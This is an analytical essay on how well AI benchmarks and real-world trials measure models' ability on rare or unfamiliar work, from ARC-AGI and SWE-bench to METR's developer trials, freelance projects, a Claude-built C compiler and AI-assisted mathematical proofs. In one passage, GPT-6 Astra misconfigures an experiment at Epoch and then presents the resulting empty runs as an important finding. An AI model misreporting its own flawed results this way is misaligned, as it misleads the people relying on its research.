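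Scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, rose in the same way. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

Scores could rise this quickly because models became better at learning unfamiliar rules, which is what the puzzles are meant to test. But once a test is public, developers can also generate puzzles like its examples and train models on them. This can make that kind of puzzle familiar to the models even if the developers never see the hidden puzzles. In the formula, a(t) then rises for one type of task and may not change for others.

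A new test released soon after the model could help distinguish between these explanations. If a model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also does much better than its predecessors on a new kind of puzzle, it has probably become better at learning in general. If it gains little, training on similar puzzles better explains its ARC-AGI-3 score. Puzzles like those in the second test would then start to appear in training data too, so testers have to keep making new tests.

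### When a test of common tasks is enough

A benchmark full of common tasks is appropriate for many users, because the model will be as familiar with their work as with the test. Most requests for a to-do list or a small website, for example, resemble earlier ones. A user with nine common tasks for every rare one can treat Model 1's score of 89% as an estimate of how often it will succeed on their work, if their tasks are otherwise similar to those in the benchmark. Common tasks are also easier to collect and grade, and a sudden drop in the score on them is a useful sign that an update has broken something.

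Another defence is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, which works only because their results are related. The six agents' scores on the esoteric-language tests were also related to their scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.6, though six agents are too few to establish much.

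Correlated scores can support a rough ranking of models, but they don't show how well a model will do on a particular kind of work. Model 2 beats Model 1 on both common and rare tasks, so the benchmark ranks them correctly, but it doesn't show that Model 1 fails on 65% of the rare tasks. Correlations are also partly due to large differences between old and new models, and someone choosing between two recent models needs a finer comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a 17-point gap between those two models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, although they were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index.

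A single benchmark score is a reasonable basis for choosing a general-purpose assistant, especially if the models' scores are far apart. It is weak evidence that a model can handle a specialised job.

### What to report with a score

Reports of benchmark scores should start by listing the languages, projects and kinds of work in the benchmark, and the share of tasks from the largest project. Readers of a SWE-bench Verified score would then know that every problem is in Python and 46% are from Django. The kind of work matters as much as the language. Alex Gu told Brodsky that benchmarks rarely include software testing or maintenance, which take up much of a programmer's time.

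Benchmark reports should also divide results into frequency bands and state which proxy for frequency they use, since a task can be common by language and rare by library. Each band needs enough tasks to keep the margin of error small. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are rare and a model completes 35% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 13 points. With 250 common and 250 rare tasks, it would be about 6 points. The larger share of rare tasks would lower the overall score, but readers could weight the two results to match their own work. For the user whose work is 60% rare tasks, the even split would reduce the margin of error on Model 1's expected success rate from about 8 points to 4.

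A benchmark report should state how much detail the task instructions give, because this varies widely between tests. Liang and colleagues report that issues in SWE-bench Verified average about 450 tokens, while the instructions in RefactorBench, another Python test, average about 15. A tester could give each task once as a short request and once with every requirement stated. The report should also say whether the agent could ask questions, since in SWE-CoWork even the best agents failed to collect many of the requirements held by their simulated colleagues.

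A report should name the harness and list the tools, the limits on time and attempts, and any documentation or internet access the agent had. Changes to this set-up can be mistaken for progress in the model. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 problems. To compare a score from before the upgrade with a later one, Epoch would have to rerun the older model on the new harness.

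## Evidence from paid work and everyday use

Benchmark designers choose their own mix of common and rare tasks. The best public evidence of the tasks users bring to AI comes from AI companies' records. Anthropic's Economic Index, published regularly, uses a model to label anonymized conversations by topic, purpose and result.

### What people ask for

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) lists the tasks in Claude Code whose share of use changes most between weekdays and weekends. The design of server software, API debugging and data storage fall the most at weekends, while the design of AI agents, automated trading and games rise the most. The labels are very broad, even though they all sound like familiar kinds of programming. "API debugging", for example, could mean work on a famous payment service or on the private API behind the port-checking plug-in.

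Outside Claude Code, about a sixth of conversations in Anthropic's chat app and in Cowork, its agent for office work, produced code or other technical work. In an earlier edition, based on data from February, coding made up 35% of the chat app's use and was moving to Claude Code, according to The Decoder. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the June edition sorts conversations by their main output. If Claude explains a bug without fixing it, for example, the conversation probably counts as an explanation.

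The ten most common tasks made up 19% of the chat app's traffic in February, down from 24% three months earlier. People therefore use the app for many kinds of work, but the records don't measure how much of their programming involves rare languages, libraries or combinations of features. The categories come from a general list of occupational tasks, and a single one can cover both a to-do list app and a script for a home-made laboratory instrument.

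The June edition gives better evidence of how much users leave for Claude to decide. Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decided for itself. Apps, websites and games had some of the highest ratings, and calculations and translations had some of the lowest. For apps and websites, Claude's replies also required about 1.7 more years of education to understand than the users' requests, compared with one year more across all outputs. This is consistent with users asking for a website in a casual sentence and accepting the model's defaults. But a simple sentence can still contain a lot of requirements, and the ratings don't show whether users liked what Claude chose.

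### Failed requests disappear from the records

People tend to stop asking an assistant for things it does badly. Usage records therefore underrepresent rare tasks and make the assistant look more successful than it would be on all of a person's work.

Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs a month, 60 common and 40 rare, and an assistant succeeds at 90% of the common jobs and 30% of the rare ones. After some disappointments, the programmer gives it all the common jobs but only 10 of the rare ones. A new model then raises the success rate on rare jobs to 60%, and the programmer starts giving it 30 of them.

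| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare jobs as a share of recorded requests | 14% | 33% |
| Success rate in the records | 81% | 80% |
| Success rate if the programmer brought all 100 jobs | 66% | 78% |

The new model is much better, but the recorded success rate falls by one percentage point because the programmer now trusts it with harder requests. Someone who saw only the records might conclude that the model had not improved.

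Other habits have the opposite effect. Some people ask for help mainly with unfamiliar work, since they can do the familiar work themselves. Someone may also make ten requests about a job that keeps failing, when a success would have taken only one. Usage records don't show which habits matter more, because they leave out the jobs that people never brought to an assistant.

It is also hard to tell from a conversation whether the work succeeded. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure of success based on Claude's answers to questions about the transcripts. But the transcripts don't show whether the code broke a week later, or whether a user who stopped replying was satisfied or had given up.

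The Decoder reports that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. They may have learned to write fuller requests, or learned which requests to avoid. Some people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would raise the average even if nobody had learned anything.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

A randomized trial can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning when people can use AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied tasks from their to-do lists, split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with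 a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of task frequency. METR didn't sort the tasks by how common they were, and the projects were public and well known, so the models had probably trained on much of their code. The developers also had unusually little to gain from an assistant, which might have saved a newcomer hours, because they already knew their way around the code and could often make a change faster than they could explain it to the assistant and check the result.

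In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, it had judged the trial's data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI (METR, 2026). In a progress report, METR (2026) says that others took part but held back tasks because they expected AI to speed those tasks up.

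Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the developer's time overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show a saving of only about 8%. Usage records have the opposite bias, because they leave out the tasks AI does worst.

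An independent analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found some evidence that developers can predict on which tasks AI will save more time. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so the result of the task can't have influenced them.

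METR concludes that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. The trial can no longer measure the effect well, partly because many developers now run several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks for an hour each, the developer may finish all three in one hour, but timing each task separately would show no saving.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both estimates can be right if people spend some of the extra speed on work that wasn't worth doing before, such as a dashboard that few colleagues will use. But these are impressions, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

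### Standards that nobody has written down

METR thought unwritten knowledge about the projects probably contributed to the slowdown in its first trial. A mature project has many rules about what its maintainers will accept, such as how much documentation a change needs or which old mistakes must stay because other programs depend on them. Some of these rules are in a contributor's guide, but the maintainers have never written others down.

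Even a famous project's unwritten rules are stated nowhere in a model's training data, though the data may include the project's code and millions of other public files in the same language. A model can sometimes infer a rule from the code. For example, if every function that reads a file closes it in the same way, a new function should probably do so too.

Existing code can also lead an agent to follow the wrong rule. Suppose a company has 200 files that use an old date function and five that use the replacement it approved last month. An agent that copies the majority will choose the old function, much as MulaRec suggested the common way to create a string when the program needed a rare one. The code would run and pass its tests, but a colleague would quickly reject it.

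One sentence naming the approved function is enough to fix this kind of rarity. But experienced developers often don't notice that they rely on such a rule until somebody breaks it. Many projects now keep a file of instructions for agents, and developers can add a rule when an agent repeats a mistake. A trial that randomly gave agents this file on half of the tasks would show how much of the lost time comes from unwritten rules. METR's trials compared work with and without AI, so they can't separate this cause from slow models or the time spent checking code.

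### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on whole freelance jobs that clients have paid for. The jobs include web apps, data analysis, games, architecture and animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects are worth over $140,000 in total and took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

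| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Anthropic's November table also lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

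Better harnesses account for some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents tested in July could operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Each project had a budget of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

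The published results don't include a breakdown of the 99 by type of project, but Scale AI described the early successes. They were mostly creative work with sound or images, such as logos and sound effects, along with some reports and data projects. Agents did well when they could create something new from a simple prompt, and badly when they had to edit existing work or follow a precise brief with many steps.

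Frequency could explain this, since logos are common online, but so could the number of acceptable answers. A client who wants a logo for a bakery might accept many different designs. One of the harder projects is to make a new 3D model of a client's existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and few results will satisfy that client, however many rings are in the training data. P(A|s), the chance that the user would accept the model's output, can therefore be high for the logo even if logos are no more common than rings.

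The ring may also require rarer knowledge than it seems to. Photographs of engagement rings are common, but the 3D design files that jewellers work from are probably scarce in public data. This is a guess, because nobody has counted how often such files appear in training data. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

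Project length doesn't explain the failures well. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional and found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, so it chose not to calculate a time horizon like METR's. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. That pattern would be surprising if agents failed at long jobs mainly because they lose track of what they are doing.

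Strict grading explains some of the failures, because work slightly worse than the professional's counts the same as useless work. But more lenient grading could have missed serious faults. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, which included redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, which a judge could notice only by opening the design file.

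Missing context probably matters less here than in most jobs, because each project comes with a written brief and the client's files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the projects as well defined and relatively self-contained, so they warn that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

The rise from six projects to 99 took about a year, and this kind of work can't have become that much more common in public data in that time. Developers may have added more of it in post-training, or models may have become better at using professional software and checking their own work. Either way, a model's failure on a rare kind of job poorly predicted what its successors could do a year later.

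### An organization's own work

Employees' tasks usually come with more history than freelancers' do. To test models on such tasks, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, one attempt and no human help. Epoch's staff graded the work against a list of qualities they would expect from a colleague.

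Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average in the first round, in October. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two nearly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Hong found that none of the six models tested in November met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

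Both leading models had the same instructions and files, so a lack of context can't by itself explain the gap between them. One model may have made better use of them. Its training data may also have suited this kind of work better, though outsiders can't check this.

A task passes only if the work meets every requirement, so a model can meet most of the requirements and still fail every task. Hong and colleagues defend this strict standard on the grounds that an employee who submitted the same work would have to revise it, and somebody would first have to find the mistakes.

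Epoch's choice of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they drop every task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for models. The chart-making task was common, short and clearly defined, so the model's success fits the frequency explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

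Some of the failures are hard to blame on missing information. In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but still designed a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher would have checked the set-up first, whatever the subject of the experiment.

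The chart's flaws may come from poor taste, or the model may know Epoch's style less well than more common ones. Epoch could test which explanation is right by asking the model for the same chart in the style of a famous newspaper, giving it the same number of examples, and having designers who know each style grade the results. If the newspaper chart were much better, unfamiliarity with Epoch's style would be the likelier cause. If both charts were cluttered, the model would need better judgment about what to leave out.

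## What large projects and new discoveries show about general ability

AI agents built a working C compiler and settled famous mathematical problems in the same year that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Some people cite such cases as proof that models have a general ability that doesn't depend on familiar examples, while sceptics cite other cases against this view.

A single success shows that a method can work, but not how often it works or how many attempts failed first. If a method works 1% of the time, someone who tries it on 100 problems has a 63% chance of having at least one success to report. A single failure is also weak evidence, since a newer model or a better harness may succeed.

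Failed attempts often go unreported. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's large release of proofs in the autumn of 2026 did not include a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) wrote, "Surely they tried it." A few weeks later, a start-up using an internal Claude model announced a proof. If Aaronson guessed correctly, OpenAI's release left out at least one failed attempt at a problem that AI could solve.

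### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the language C. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and uses only Rust's standard library.

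The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also build the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried.

Carlini put a lot of work into testing the agents' code, although Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes the supervision as minimal. He found good test suites, wrote programs to check the results, and added new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. When new features kept breaking old ones, he set up automatic checks on every change.

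The agents also had help from GCC, an established open-source C compiler. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

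The compiler has serious limits. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces slower code than GCC with optimizations off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. The agents also couldn't get the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors under Linux's 32-kilobyte limit. Their version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.

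This task was common by most of the units used to measure frequency. C is among the best-known languages, textbooks explain how to write a compiler for it, and the source code of several complete compilers is public, as are many of the tests. As with the SQLite-compatible engines that OpenAI's models built in 20 languages, the program was famous before the agents started. This particular codebase was new, and the combination of requirements probably was too, since few public C compilers are likely to be written in Rust, use no outside code and be able to build Linux.

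Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he concluded that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI, which makes design more important for people. The project fits that conclusion because the agents implemented a design that programmers already understood well.

Familiarity can't explain the whole result, though. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The developers of all these models had access to the textbooks and open compilers, so something else must have improved.

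A company that wanted a compiler for its own internal language would lack most of these advantages. It would have no existing compiler like GCC to compare with and no public test suite, and somebody would have to write down the language's exact rules. Giving the same agents an invented language as complex as C, with a full specification but no reference compiler, would show how much the familiar material had contributed.

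### Factoring records on graphics chips

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Researchers measure progress at factoring on a published list of such products. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports two records in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a number of 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored one of 896. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020.

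Scientific American initially reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, though it mentioned conflicting accounts from Cognition's agent, Devin. Ivezic credits Devin with helping. For the second record, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the graphics chips that also train AI models. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. Lu's run took 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices, according to his write-up as quoted on Hacker News, but it used spare chips.

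Neither record needed new mathematics. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls them "faster engineering, not a math break". The software uses the number field sieve, which first collects an enormous number of useful pairs of integers and then combines them to find the factors. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had already described how to run one demanding part of the collecting step on a GPU, so moving the method to GPUs also had a partial precedent.

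Few programmers ever work on a number field sieve, but the agents didn't have to recall one from training because they started with working software. This is similar to giving a model the company's existing plug-ins before asking for a new one. The result was also easy to check, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors and anyone can multiply them.

### Karpathy's objection, and what he changed his mind about

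Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed coding agents on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He said that agents were good at "stuff that occurs very often on the Internet", but that nanochat wasn't like that, and they were "not net useful" for most of it.

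Karpathy's main example was training a model on eight GPUs, which requires combining the corrections that each GPU calculates. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, has a standard component that does this. He had deliberately written his own routine instead, but the models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added error handling that he didn't want and called outdated functions.

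A model that relies on frequency to infer what its user wants would be expected to behave this way. The code it was given showed that the unusual choice was deliberate, but it still favoured the usual one. Lack of knowledge seems a less likely cause. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the techniques in nanochat were probably in published papers, Karpathy replied that the models knew about them but couldn't fit them into his code and its assumptions.

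Karpathy did find the models helpful when he rewrote nanochat's tokenizer in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to compare the two. The compiler project also had the advantages of a working reference and an automatic check. Karpathy's account is one expert's impression of one project, and he didn't count successes or try the same tasks in a more conventional codebase.

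Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, reports that by December 2025 Karpathy had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it to agents. In March 2026, Karpathy said he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

He has therefore abandoned the view that agents aren't worth using. It is less clear whether he has abandoned his explanation, because Ma describes how much he delegates but not how unusual the code is. The amount of unusual code on the internet can't have grown much in two months, so the change probably came from better models, harnesses or ways of using them. Repeating the nanochat project with a new model wouldn't settle the matter, since nanochat has been public since October 2025 and may now be in the training data.

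### Answers that nobody had written down

The best evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have seen comes from mathematics. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place.

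Alpöge's counterexample, found with Claude Fable, has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that checking this takes only a brief calculation, but that the map looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". A map of this size has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three formulas, while 1,329 coefficients in the determinant would all have to be zero.

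Mathematicians later found a simpler way to understand the map. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear expression, so three starting points lead to the same cubic. The hard part is restricting the starting points to a set that behaves exactly like ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why this works. The pieces are familiar algebra, but nobody had combined them in this way.

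People also contributed to the discovery. Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which confirms the result with a proof checker. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* points out that outsiders didn't know in July how Alpöge had prompted the model.

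OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture required a longer argument. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns in arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The conjecture is that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

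Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, describes the proof's innovation as "a new code construction". A code here is a way of storing information with built-in redundancy, not a computer program. Earlier attempts at a proof used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck. Moshkovitz calls the new one "Hadamard with a noise test", so it seems to develop an older idea in a way that got past the obstacle. OpenAI also published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

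In one case, a model that merely repeated the most common published answer would have been wrong. Since 1947, mathematicians had wondered whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper asserted that it doesn't. In August 2026, Alpöge announced that Claude had found one, Kakaes reports in *Transformation*.

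### A new answer to a familiar kind of question

These results refute the claim that models can only reproduce what is in their training data. Models may still only recombine familiar parts, but human mathematicians also build proofs from known definitions and methods, so this would not set a clear limit on what models can do.

How well models handle rare kinds of work is a separate issue. The theorems were new, but proving theorems is familiar to these models because public text contains many proofs and developers can generate practice problems with checkable answers. A script for a home-made laboratory instrument may need no new ideas and still be harder for a model, because little in its training resembles the instrument.

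The discoveries also had exact goals and, in the end, reliable checks, which make a low success rate tolerable. Suppose a method produces a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt quickly, the user can keep trying until one passes. Without a check, the user would have 1,000 candidate answers, 999 of them wrong. Kakaes reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to resolve a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

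A proof can pass an exact check for correctness and still be hard to read. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, called the paper on the six-dimensional sphere "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge took the blame, saying he had been too excited to explain the result clearly. Moshkovitz writes that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture isn't especially readable for human mathematicians either. Nobody has an automatic test for clarity that is as reliable as a proof checker is for correctness.

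### "It succeeded, so it must have been in-distribution"

When a model does something unexpected, people often reply that the task must have been in-distribution. This is easy to believe about the C compiler, because textbooks and open-source compilers are easy to find. Someone could argue the same about the Jacobian counterexample by pointing to the familiar algebra in the later explanation.

The argument is circular if success is the only evidence of similarity. Someone who labels every success in-distribution and every failure out-of-distribution can never be wrong, but can't predict whether a model will succeed at the next task. Likewise, the agents' trouble with 16-bit code doesn't prove that such code was rare in the training data, since fitting it into 32 kilobytes may simply be hard.

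GPT-5.4 failed almost every Brainfuck problem in a single reply but solved almost all of them as an agent with an interpreter. Neither the problems nor the training data had changed, so it makes more sense to say that the language was rare both times and that tools helped the model solve the problems. Defining similarity to the training data by success would mean that the interpreter moved the problems from out-of-distribution to in-distribution.

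To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure similarity before they know the results. CloudAPIBench did this by classifying API calls by how often they appear in public code. Large projects are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the researchers compare. The exact text of Carlini's compiler may be unlike that of any other program, but its main parts and algorithms are probably much like those of many others. Someone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can always find one that makes a success look familiar, if there are enough measures to choose from.

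A fair test could start with 20 projects that experts expect to take a person about the same time. Other experts, who don't know how any model has done, would rate each project for the number of similar public programs, the amount of documentation and the popularity of its language and libraries. The researchers would publish these ratings, run the same agents several times on every project, and report all the attempts. If the agents succeeded more often on projects rated as more familiar, that would show that familiarity helps predict success. Doing as well on the least familiar projects as on the most familiar would be evidence against the claim that agents need familiar work.

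### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a way round this argument in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Leaving out most of the detail, the credit for reaching a given level of skill is proportional to

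generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the system couldn't have got from its practice examples. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and both learn to write programs in a company's private language that are correct in 90% of attempts. The first needs 20 example programs and the second needs 2,000. They would score equally on a test of final skill, but the first would score much higher on Chollet's measure. If the company has only 50 programs in that language, the second agent won't reach 90%.

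On this view, the C compiler is an impressive product, but it is hard to tell how much intelligence it shows. The final run used 2 billion tokens of input, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many compilers the model had already learned from. The mathematical discoveries have a large generalization difficulty, since no existing text contained the answers, but the systems that made them also drew on enormous, unknown amounts of prior knowledge and experience.

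Chollet's formula can't give an exact score for these models because it relies on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general method can calculate. His puzzles, a practical substitute, require only simple ideas such as objects and counting, which is meant to keep differences in prior knowledge small. But practice on similar puzzles counts as experience, and a plain score, such as those reported for ARC-AGI-3, doesn't adjust for it.

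Researchers could get closer to the definition by inventing a library after a model's training ends. They would give the model no examples, then 5, then 50, and record how quickly its pass rate rises on new tasks. The library would not be in the training data, though the model might still benefit from knowing similar ones. Comparing conventional libraries with deliberately odd ones would show how much of the learning depends on that similarity.
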